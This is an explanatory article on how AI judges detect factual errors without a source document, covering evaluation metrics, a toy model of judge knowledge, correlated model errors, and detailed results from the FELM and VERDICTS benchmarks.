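# Finding factual errors without a source: how an AI judge is limited by what it knows

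## Judging facts without a source: terms and measures

Researchers and companies use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check what other language models write. A model used this way is called a judge. It reads a question and a candidate, which is an answer or longer text from another model (the candidate model), and returns a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Often the judge has no source document, search tool or answer key, which is called closed-book judging. It then depends on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can draw from its trained weights, and it may accept a false claim because it lacks the fact that would expose it.

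*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives an example in which the candidate model, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, was asked who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in the cartoon SpongeBob SquarePants. It answered Steve Carell. The judge, a larger model of the same family called Qwen3-14B, was told to use its own knowledge. It accepted the answer and called it "a well-documented fact". The researchers then ran a web search on the question and added the top three results to the judge's prompt. The first result, from Wikipedia, named Johnny Depp, as does the answer key, and the judge rejected Carell. A judge that has the answer key can do this without knowing anything about cartoons, because it only has to see that two names differ. The researchers used an older model with 7 billion parameters for that task.

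A reference is an answer or source text that a judge can compare with the candidate. Even with a reference, a judge's beliefs affect its grading. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), judges graded less accurately when the experimenters replaced the reference with one that contradicted the judge's knowledge. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched that knowledge.

People do without references mainly because references are expensive. Badshah and colleagues point out that answer keys cost a lot at scale, that some subjects need specialists to write them, and that no key exists for questions users have yet to ask. So closed-book judges score models in evaluations and supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write a reward without a reference as R(q, r), where q is the question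 and r is the response, and a reward with a reference as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the true answer.

Measuring how good a judge is requires labels that do not come from a model. Labels from a second model would measure how often the two models agree, and would count a mistake that both make as a success. Human labelling is also difficult. For *FELM*, a benchmark of ChatGPT's errors, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried crowd workers first and then turned to six experts. Two experts agreed on about 94% of text segments in mathematics but only 81.5% in world knowledge, before discussion and review settled the rest.

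### Missing facts and faulty steps

Chen and colleagues distinguish knowledge errors, where the text contains false information, from reasoning errors, where the logic or calculation fails. The difference matters a great deal for a closed-book judge. If a candidate says that 17 × 24 = 398, the judge can work out from the question alone that the answer is 408. But to check a claim about who voiced a cartoon surfer, it has to rely on what it already knows.

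*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) makes a similar distinction about checking. Checking a fact is recognition, like picking a name from a list, while checking a computation can mean working through it, which for many problems takes less effort than finding the solution. Experimenters like mathematics because its answers are easy to mark, but a judge that does well at it has mostly shown that it can work problems, which is weak evidence of how well it knows facts.

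Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a limit on what thinking can do for a missing fact. They treat a rare fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, as a draw from m equally likely answers that no other fact helps to predict. Let A be the right answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while it thinks, and R its final response. T can depend on A only through M, and R only through T. For any given question, therefore,

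I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Thinking can rework what the weights hold but cannot add to it. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a minimum error rate of 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m. For a birthday with 365 possible dates, and a model with no information about it, the minimum is 88%. (The bound is loose: a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time.)

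The theorem is about answering questions. A judge is in a slightly better position because it also sees the candidate answer, and the model that wrote it may have had the fact. But a judge without the fact can only use clues such as hedged wording.

The experiments mostly fit this account. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, on three sets of factual questions with no outside help. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. In a separate test on hard-to-find facts, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning did not change accuracy and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

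In a related test, Badshah and colleagues measured what share of its verdicts a judge could return, abstaining on the rest, while keeping the error rate among those returned below 20%. On HotpotQA, whose questions each draw on several facts, Qwen3-8B could return 5% of verdicts on its own and 7% after reviewing its own verdict. When it could fall back on search, it could return 74%. The search evidence does not account for all of the increase, since the search prompt reached 57% even with the results left blank.

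*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) divides missing facts into those a model never stored and those it stored but cannot reliably produce when asked. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model could not recall directly, but it seldom supplied a fact that the model had not stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports gains even on one-step questions, which require no reasoning, partly because the model writes down related facts that help it recall the right one. So a judge that thinks longer may recall a fact it seemed to lack, provided it learned that fact in training.

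A judge also misses some reasoning errors that it could in principle catch. Yan and colleagues gave judges 2,000 answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, half of them wrong. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% correctly with the reference answer and 78.9% without it, and most other judges' accuracy fell by between 5 and 18 points. Still, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that filtering answers through a judge helped most in mathematics and logic.

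### Measures of a judge

Take 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. A judge flags 160 claims as false, and 128 of those flags are right.

The judge misses 72 of the 200 false claims, so its miss rate, the share of false claims that it accepts, is 36%. It wrongly flags 32 of the 800 true claims, so its false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that it rejects, is 4%. Recall is the share of false claims that the judge flags, here 64%, and always equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 128 of 160, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), here 71%.

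In these figures, "false" is the positive class, the one the judge is trying to detect. Papers differ on this. Lu and colleagues treat "accept" as positive, so their false-positive rate is the miss rate here.

Recall depends heavily on whether the judge has the source document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked answers that contained 562 human-marked errors. It found 366 of them without the source (65% recall) and 514 with it (91%), though the gain appeared only under a generous rule for matching the errors the judge reported to the marked ones. The errors contradicted the source but not the rest of the answer, so a check for internal consistency could not find them.

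Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89.6% for the judge with 160 flags, but a judge that accepts everything would score 80%. Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of always guessing the more common class, which leaves the first judge with 9.6 points. Balanced accuracy instead averages the share of false claims rejected and the share of true claims accepted, which gives the first judge (64% + 96%) / 2 = 80%, compared with 50% for chance.

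F1 can overstate a judge's ability in the opposite way, because flagging responses indiscriminately can raise the score. About a third of the responses in FELM contain an error, so a judge that flagged every response would have an F1 of 50%. The open model Vicuna-33B had an F1 of about 48% on FELM, but its balanced accuracy was near chance.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. The judge flags 16% of claims, and 20% are false according to the true labels. Two raters flagging claims at random at those rates would agree 70.4% of the time. The observed agreement is 89.6%, so kappa is (0.896 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or 0.65.

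### A simple model of a judge's knowledge

The numbers above come from a toy model, which is an illustration and not a finding. Suppose that a judge knows a share k of the relevant facts and judges those claims correctly. It accepts any other claim with probability a. Its recall on false claims is then

k + (1 − k)(1 − a),

because it rejects every false claim it knows about and, by luck, a share 1 − a of the rest. Its false-alarm rate is (1 − k)(1 − a). With 20 false claims in every 100, the model gives these results:

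| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0.6, a = 0.9 | 64% | 4% | 89.6% | 80% |
| k = 0.3, a = 0.9 | 37% | 7% | 81.8% | 65% |
| k = 0.6, a = 0.1 | 96% | 36% | 70.4% | 80% |
| accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

When the judge's knowledge falls from 0.6 to 0.3, its accuracy drops by fewer than 8 points, but it goes from catching most false claims to missing most of them. Accuracy stays high despite such misses whenever false claims are rare and the judge tends to accept claims it does not know about.

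The judge with a = 0.1 knows as much as the one with a = 0.9, but its recall is 96% because it rejects nearly everything unfamiliar, true or false. Recall alone therefore doesn't measure how much a judge knows. Recall minus the false-alarm rate does, at least in this model, because the term (1 − k)(1 − a) cancels and leaves k. Balanced accuracy also depends only on k and equals (1 + k) / 2.

In practice, AI judges are sometimes highly suspicious of unfamiliar claims. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that a judge without the needed evidence falls back on its prior beliefs and may reject a valid approach it does not know. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two small judges, phi4 and Llama 3.2, accepted none of the true new facts presented without a source. They accepted 4% and 1%, respectively, of legitimate updates to older facts.

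### Shared ignorance

So far k has been the same for true and false claims, which favors the judge. A candidate model tends to go wrong where it lacks the fact, and a judge trained on much the same text is likely to lack it too. This shared ignorance makes k lower for false claims. Suppose the judge knows the facts behind 70% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones. With 80 true claims and 20 false ones, it still knows the facts behind 60% of them overall. If a stays at 0.9, recall falls from 64% to 28%, while accuracy falls only from 89.6% to 83.2%. Someone who estimated k from the judge's score on a general quiz would expect it to catch more than twice as many errors as it does.

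There is good evidence that models' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The overlap was larger between accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of it may come from tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key rather than from facts the models lack. Using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the marking model were counted as correct.

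Lu and colleagues found a related pattern in judges that work through each problem. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or its own model family. Adding more judges only partly helps, because their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different providers.

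A false belief shared by the judge and the candidate model is worse than a shared gap in knowledge, because a judge with a gap might still reject the false claim by luck. The toy model leaves out shared false beliefs. In the Steve Carell case, the judge came from the same family as the candidate model and confidently accepted the error. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to expose such shared mistakes, and Kim and colleagues propose checking each pairing of judge and candidate model against true answers.

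## FELM: finding ChatGPT's own errors

In 2023 Chen and colleagues published FELM (Factuality Evaluation of large Language Models), a test of whether language models can find the factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. Earlier benchmarks mostly used claims that people had written, or summaries that a judge could check against a document. HaluEval, also from 2023, used text from ChatGPT, but its makers had prompted the model to produce errors. FELM contains errors that ChatGPT made while answering normally. The judges in the original experiments all date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but researchers still use the data.

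### Building the benchmark

Chen and colleagues collected questions in five domains. Many of the world-knowledge questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The science and technology questions came mainly from Quora and exams. ChatGPT itself generated many of the requests for writing and recommendations. For mathematics and reasoning, they mostly picked problems that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had got wrong. They also took questions from blog posts and Twitter threads about ChatGPT's failures. The share of wrong answers in FELM is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT erred in ordinary use.

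ChatGPT answered each question without seeing any example answers. The researchers then split each response into segments, usually single sentences. A sentence splitter handles lists and formulas badly, so they had ChatGPT split the mathematics and recommendation responses.

Two of the six experts labelled each response, using Google and other tools. If a segment was wrong, they described the error and assigned it a type. They also recorded links to web pages that supported or contradicted the text. One of the researchers reviewed every response, and a second reviewer then went through the whole set. In a check of 100 responses, the researchers judged all the linked pages reliable.

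| Domain | Responses | Responses with an error | Segments | Wrong segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World knowledge | 184 | 46.2% | 532 | 147 |
| Science and technology | 125 | 31.2% | 683 | 101 |
| Writing and recommendation | 136 | 34.6% | 1,586 | 267 |
| Mathematics | 194 | 33.0% | 599 | 122 |
| Reasoning | 208 | 22.6% | 1,025 | 148 |
| All | 847 | 33.3% | 4,425 | 785 |

The counts above come from the paper's table of statistics, where the counts for each domain add up to the totals. The paper's text gives different totals of 817 responses and 3,948 segments.

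The experts used four error types, including the knowledge errors and reasoning errors described earlier. ChatGPT made a knowledge error when it answered that Barbara Liskov was the first woman to receive a PhD in computer science. According to the experts' note, it was Mary Kenneth Keller, in 1965. ChatGPT made a reasoning error when it was asked which of inch, kilogram, centimeter and yard doesn't belong and chose yard. The label "irrelevant" covers content that doesn't fit the request, such as a book offered to someone who wanted online courses. In a "fooled" error, ChatGPT accepts a false premise. One user asked whether to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on a Friday the 13th, and ChatGPT reassured the user without pointing out that January 1 is never the 13th.

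A judge can catch the yard and New Year's Day errors with almost no specialized knowledge, but it needs to know a particular fact to catch the Liskov error. All the errors in the mathematics and reasoning domains count as reasoning errors, and those two domains supply nearly half the responses. The overall scores therefore combine reasoning ability with factual knowledge, and the world-knowledge scores are a better measure of what a judge knows.

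### How the judges worked

In the segment-based method, the judge receives the question and a numbered list of segments. It replies with the numbers of the segments that contain errors, or with a phrase meaning that all are correct. The prompt includes one worked example.

The claim-based method adds a step in which a model first breaks each segment into short claims that each contain one fact. For example, a sentence about the World Happiness Report becomes three claims: that the report is annual, that a United Nations network publishes it, and that it ranks countries by happiness. The judge then lists the false claims, and a segment counts as wrong if any of its claims is on the list. Chen and colleagues did not use this method for mathematics and reasoning, where one step depends on another and a claim may mean nothing on its own.

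The researchers ran each method in four forms. In the plain form, the judge received only the question and the text. In the chain-of-thought form, it wrote out its reasoning before giving the verdict. Both forms are closed-book. In the third form, the judge also received the experts' reference links, but only as web addresses it could not open. In the fourth, it received text from the linked pages. The researchers split each page into chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, to choose the most relevant chunk. If there were several links, the judge received a chunk from each.

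The experts supplied no links for mathematics and reasoning. For those domains, the overall scores with links or documents simply reuse the plain results.

### What the judges caught

The judges were Vicuna-33B and the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The table gives segment-level scores in percent, with "wrong" as the positive class. The methods are segment-based unless the row is labeled as claim-based. The last row shows the score of a judge that flags every segment.

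| Judge | F1, all domains | Precision | Recall | F1, world knowledge | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, plain | 35.4 | 64.0 | 24.4 | 40.2 | 76.9 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 42.0 | 68.1 | 30.4 | 50.2 | 79.4 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4, links | 45.0 | 69.8 | 33.2 | 50.2 | 82.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4, documents | 48.3 | 62.9 | 39.2 | 53.6 | 80.8 | 40.1 |
| ChatGPT, plain | 4.9 | 15.5 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 27.6 | 5.4 |
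| ChatGPT, documents | 15.7 | 35.6 | 10.1 | 25.2 | 34.9 | 19.7 |
| ChatGPT, claims and documents | 25.5 | 34.3 | 20.3 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 29.9 |
| Vicuna-33B, plain | 28.9 | 18.0 | 73.3 | 42.1 | 29.6 | 72.8 |
| Flagging everything | 30.1 | 17.7 | 100 | 43.3 | 27.6 | 100 |

GPT-4 in its plain form flagged about 300 of the 4,425 segments, and about 192 of those flags were right. It missed the other 593 errors, 76% of the total, so the absence of a flag was weak evidence that a segment was correct. It wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct segments.

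Plain GPT-4's recall varied widely by domain. It caught 47% of the wrong segments in reasoning and 30% in mathematics, but 27% in world knowledge, 13% in writing and recommendation and 12% in science and technology. This is roughly what one would expect if a judge can find a faulty step by reasoning but can't work out a fact it doesn't know. Length may also have lowered recall in writing and recommendation, where responses averaged 211 tokens, four times as many as in world knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that sparse errors are harder to find in long text.

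Chain of thought helped GPT-4 most in reasoning, where recall rose from 47% to 60%. It also raised recall in world knowledge from 27% to 37%, with no loss of precision. Later research found that thinking can bring back facts a model has stored but cannot retrieve directly, which would explain this gain. In science and technology, recall rose only from 12% to 16%.

Splitting segments into claims helped ChatGPT and hurt GPT-4. In the plain form, ChatGPT's F1 rose from 4.9 to 11.8, while GPT-4's fell from 35.4 to 33.1 and its precision dropped from 64.0% to 45.8%. GPT-4 probably lost precision because a single flagged claim marks the whole segment as wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of true claims, each independently, it will wrongly flag about 11% of correct four-claim segments. This affects a judge less if it flags almost nothing, as ChatGPT did.

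### The score for flagging everything

If a share p of the items is wrong, a judge that flags every item has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). For whole responses in FELM, this gives the score of 50 mentioned earlier. At the segment level, 785 of the 4,425 segments are wrong (17.7%), so the F1 is 30.1.

Vicuna's plain segment score of 28.9 is below this baseline, and so is GPT-4's plain score of 48.3 on whole responses (precision 62.4%, recall 39.4%). Vicuna flagged about 73% of the wrong segments and about 72% of the correct ones, so its balanced accuracy was 50.6%, barely above chance. GPT-4 could tell wrong responses from correct ones to some extent, with a balanced accuracy of 63.8%, but it flagged too few of the wrong ones to get a good F1.

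The problem is worse in world knowledge, where 46% of responses contain an error and the judge that flags everything scores 63.2. None of the 24 combinations of model and method reached that score. GPT-4 came closest to it with 61.4 when it judged claims using chain of thought, although its balanced accuracy there was 67.0%.

Balanced accuracy also gives a rough estimate of k, the share of relevant facts that the judge knows in the previous section's toy model. On world-knowledge segments, GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 62.0% in the plain form (a k of 0.24) and 66.5% with chain of thought (a k of 0.33). ChatGPT's was 50.0%, which corresponds to a k of zero. ChatGPT very likely knew some of the relevant facts, so something besides ignorance must have lowered its score.

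### Links and documents

Documents raised GPT-4's overall segment F1 by 12.9 points with either method. For ChatGPT the gain was 10.8 points with segments and 13.7 with claims. (These gains follow from the paper's table of results. Its running text gives 5.5 points for GPT-4 and 6.4 for ChatGPT, which the table does not support.)

The overall figures understate how much the documents helped, because two of the five domains had none. In the other three, segment-based GPT-4 caught about 86 of roughly 515 wrong segments in the plain form and about 202 with documents, raising its recall from 17% to 39%. Most of the additional errors it caught were in the writing and recommendation domain, where recall rose from 13% to 44%. The documents helped much less in world knowledge, where GPT-4 caught 40 of the 147 errors in the plain form, 54 with chain of thought and 59 with documents. The experiments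 did not combine documents with chain of thought, which might have caught more.

These conditions were easy for a judge because the experts had already picked out pages that supported or contradicted the text. A judge that searches the web itself has to find such pages and decide whether to trust them. Even with the experts' help, GPT-4 missed about six in ten errors in the domains that had documents. Some of those misses were failures of retrieval, since BM25 can pick a chunk that shares many words with the query but lacks the sentence that matters.

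Bare links, which GPT-4 couldn't open, raised its overall F1 from 35.4 to 45.0, about three-quarters of the gain from the documents. Chen and colleagues note that a link often contains useful information itself. For instance, the Wikipedia link for the Liskov question ends in Mary Kenneth Keller's name, which gives the judge the right answer or at least a strong hint. Some of the gain may therefore come from facts that GPT-4 had stored and could use once it had a hint. The score with links doesn't show how well a judge performs closed-book, where it gets no such hints.

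### Is it harder to find one's own errors?

In its plain form, ChatGPT caught 23 of the 785 wrong segments. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because ChatGPT made the errors itself, and a model typically has more trouble detecting its own mistakes. This is plausible, because a model that judges its own answers has all the same gaps in knowledge as when it wrote them.

Vicuna and GPT-4, the other two judges, didn't write the responses, so their results partly test whether ChatGPT did badly because it was judging its own work. Vicuna had far higher recall than ChatGPT, but it flagged correct segments just as readily, and its balanced accuracy of 50.6% was hardly better than ChatGPT's 49.7%. So a judge could fail on FELM without having written the errors. GPT-4 did better, at 60.7%, but it was also a much stronger model, so we can't tell from these results whether it did better for that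 reason or because it hadn't written the responses.

ChatGPT's results with documents are also evidence that authorship wasn't the main cause of its missed errors. If it had missed them only because it lacked the same facts as when it wrote the answers, giving it a page with the right fact should have fixed most of the problem. With documents and claims together, it still missed 70% of the wrong segments in world knowledge. It seems to have been biased against flagging errors, or poor at comparing a text with a source, or both.

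Another experiment with ChatGPT supports the same conclusion. The researchers sampled nine chain-of-thought verdicts for each response and took the majority, a technique called self-consistency. ChatGPT's F1 on whole responses rose from 11.0 to 23.1, which the paper presents as a significant improvement. But ChatGPT was flagging more responses without getting any better at picking out the ones with errors. Recall rose from 6.4% to 19.0%, while precision fell from 39.1% to 29.4%, below the roughly 33% expected from flagging responses at random.

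A proper test needs errors from several candidate models, with the same judges for all of them. FELM has only one candidate model. Lu and colleagues compared several and found that judges were more lenient toward their own wrong answers. So the suggestion may well be right in general, but FELM offers little evidence for it.

### Results with newer models

No one appears to have published closed-book scores on FELM for a leading judge of 2025 or 2026. The closest results come from fact-checking systems, which mostly use FELM's world-knowledge part or give the judge something to compare the text with.

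In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) tested two 2024 OpenAI models as judges of the 184 world-knowledge responses, 85 of which contain an error. The models judged each response as a whole. Without search, GPT-4o caught 55% of the wrong responses with a precision of 77%. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 with chain of thought caught 48% with a precision of 82%, about six fewer responses. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught only 36%. With a web search tool, GPT-4o caught 54%, almost the same as without it.

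Without search, GPT-4o had an F1 of 65, barely above the 63 that a judge would get by flagging all 184 responses. Xie and colleagues list that baseline at 44, which makes GPT-4o's lead look much larger. They give the baseline a precision of 28%, which matches the share of world-knowledge segments that are wrong. But they were judging whole responses, 46% of which are wrong, so the precision should be 46%.

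They attribute the small effect of search to this part of FELM being mostly common knowledge. The labels may be another reason, since the experts agreed least on world knowledge. Xie and colleagues reviewed 66 cases from FELM that their system got wrong and attributed half of them to problems with the benchmark. Twelve items made no claim (one was just the name Elvis Presley), eleven were unclear or subjective, and ten had labels that looked wrong. They traced only three failures to a false belief of the judge and nine to missing or inaccurate evidence. Their system could search the web, so a closed-book judge would probably fail more often for lack of knowledge. Still, some of the "misses" in every world-knowledge score on FELM are probably faults in the data.

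Goel, Schwartz and Qi used all 847 responses in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025). Their system collects ten new answers to each question from four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A judge then compares every sentence of ChatGPT's response with each new answer and marks the sentence as supported, contradicted or neither. The system combines the marks into a score, in which a contradiction counts twice as much as support.

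With the small model Claude 3 Haiku as judge, the system had a recall of 53.1%, a precision of 45.8% and a segment F1 of 49.2, slightly higher than GPT-4's F1 of 48.3 with the experts' documents. The researchers also tried a cheaper mode in which the judge assesses all the sentences at once. In that mode, Haiku caught 72.2% of the wrong segments, and Claude 4 Sonnet caught 86.7% with a precision of 41.5%. Balanced accuracy was 72.9% for Haiku and 80.1% for Sonnet.

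The Sonnet judge missed 13% of errors, compared with 76% for plain GPT-4 in 2023. But it also flagged about a quarter of the correct segments, so most of its flags were wrong. The ten answers also served as improvised references, so this was not closed-book judging in the usual sense. Nothing in those answers came from outside the models, which suggests that the models of 2025 together held many of the facts that ChatGPT got wrong. The result doesn't show how much Sonnet would catch from its own knowledge, and Goel and colleagues give no separate score for world knowledge.

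They acknowledge that if the models tend to repeat the same false claim, agreement between the answers makes the claim look right. Using different models should reduce this risk, but on FELM it made little difference. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote all ten answers, balanced accuracy on segments was 69.8%, the same as with four models, though F1 on whole responses fell from 65.1 to 62.0.

Other recent studies use FELM for narrower purposes. *Efficient Dynamic Clustering-Based Document Compression for Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) compares ways of preparing retrieved text for a judge, and its method reaches a balanced accuracy of 64.0% with ten retrieved passages. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025) compares knowledge bases from which a judge can retrieve text. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that small open models assign to the words of a response, instead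 of asking for a verdict. It takes the least probable pair of neighboring words as a sign of a possible error.

The nearest parallel for a newer judge is *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), which tests models on a different dataset of errors in text written by people. Most of these errors take knowledge to detect. GPT-5.4 did best, with a sentence-level F1 of 43.8 after seeing a few examples. F1 depends on the share of sentences that are wrong, so one can't measure three years of progress by comparing this score with GPT-4's 35.4 on FELM. The result does suggest that finding factual errors was still difficult for a strong model in 2026.

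### Limits of the data

All the responses come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Chen and colleagues warn that a judge may perform differently on text from other models. Newer models make different mistakes, and a judge that catches an old ChatGPT error about Barbara Liskov may miss a subtler one. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which introduces a dataset of errors in answers to hard questions, describes FELM as the dataset most similar to its own but notes that FELM does not focus mainly on questions requiring expertise.

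The dataset is also small when divided by domain. World knowledge has 147 wrong segments, and GPT-4's recall of 27.2% on them has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because this estimate assumes the errors are independent, and several often come from the same response. Science and technology has only 101 wrong segments, of which plain GPT-4 caught 12. A difference of a few points between methods in a single domain is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

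FELM's labels treat all errors alike, whether ChatGPT got the main answer wrong or a passing detail. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Japanese benchmark that separates claims that directly answer the question from supplementary ones. All six models tested were less accurate on the direct answers. If the same holds for FELM, its scores overstate judges' accuracy on the claims users care about most.

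Facts also change. The worked example in FELM's prompt marks "440 reactors in 30 countries" as wrong because, as of May 2023, the world had 410 operable nuclear power reactors in 32 countries. A judge whose knowledge came from another year could reasonably disagree. Niwa and colleagues point out that FELM does not record the date for which its labels hold, so a judge cannot know which year's facts to apply. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) met this problem when testing a search-based checker on the world-knowledge part, and used the FELM paper's publication date as the cut-off for search results. A closed-book judge's knowledge cannot be limited to a date in this way. The more recent its training data, the more often it may disagree with a label that was correct in 2023, and the benchmark then counts a correct verdict as an error.

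Recent training data can also raise a judge's score. FELM has been public since 2023, including the experts' comments, which often state the right answer. Many of its questions come from older public benchmarks. The versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT in the original experiments predate the dataset, so they can't have learned its labels. A judge trained since then may have learned from the FELM files that the answer to the Liskov question is Mary Kenneth Keller.

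## Expert-graded answers, with and without an answer key

The FELM experiments counted the errors that judges missed, but did not check whether a judge could answer the questions itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested both. They had language models answer a set of questions, asked experts to mark the answers, and then had five of the models judge the same answers. This let them compare a judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on questions it had got wrong. They also changed the reference answer in the judge's prompt, keeping the questions and responses the same, to see what happened when a judge received an answer it had lacked.

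### The questions and the experts' labels

Most of the questions come from BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark), which the researchers created for the study. It has 80 conversations with two questions each, 160 in all. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote the questions and the reference answers. They kept questions that were difficult, unambiguous and self-contained. Some of the analysts then checked every reference answer, and any correction they proposed went through the same check.

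One conversation begins with the rules for small leases in IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. In the follow-up, a company leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. The task is to work out how this affects the company's 2023 accounts. Telephones count as low-value assets, so the company may spread the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. That makes $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months of 2023, of which the company has yet to pay $4,875. A judge grading an answer without a reference has to know that this simplified rule exists and get the arithmetic right.

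The other 40 questions are the mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot benchmark. A language model wrote the benchmark's original reference answers, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, because it evaluates (−1) × (3 − 0) as 3 instead of −3. The correct area is 3. The researchers corrected the faulty references by hand.

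The resulting dataset, VERDICTS, has labels for 1,200 responses, an average of six per question. Three experts labeled each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The experts did not always agree. For one GPT-4o answer about the difference between defined benefit and defined contribution pension plans, one expert chose "correct" and two chose "not sure".

The experts could see the reference while they graded and were told to grade as if it were right. They were to mark a response incorrect if its steps contradicted the reference, even if it reached the right result. If a response merely left something out, they were to lean toward "correct". The labels therefore measure agreement with a carefully checked reference, which is close to correctness but not identical, because even a reference that experts have checked can contain mistakes. For example, one published BFF-Bench reference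 gives 183,160,000 / 550,750,000 as 33.24%, when it is 33.26%, though the error disappears when the answer is rounded to 33%.

### Agreement with five kinds of reference

The judges did two tasks. In single grading, the judge reads one response and decides whether it is correct. In pairwise grading, it reads two responses and decides which is more correct.

Krumdick and colleagues ran these tasks with five reference settings. With "none", the judge works closed-book. With "self", the prompt includes the judge's own answer to the question, and with "human" it includes the expert reference. A "wrong" reference answers the right question but contains an error, and a "random" reference is unrelated to the question. The standard prompt tells the judge that the reference is always correct.

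The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge's verdicts and the experts' consensus for the first three kinds of reference. Each judge has two rows, one for questions it had answered correctly and one for questions it had got wrong.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | Pairwise, none | Pairwise, self | Pairwise, human | Single, none | Single, self | Single, human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
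| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
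| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

In pairwise grading without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. Chance agreement should be one half for a choice between two responses in random order, so these kappas would mean GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 89% and 65% of the time. Phi 4 did no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

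When the judges received their own answers as references, their pairwise kappa rose on the questions they had answered correctly, reaching 0.86 for GPT-4o. On the questions they had got wrong, it fell or stayed the same for all five judges, dropping to 0.16 for GPT-4o. The margins of error are mostly between 0.06 and 0.09, so the individual drops are uncertain, but there is no sign that seeing its own wrong answer helps a judge in this task.

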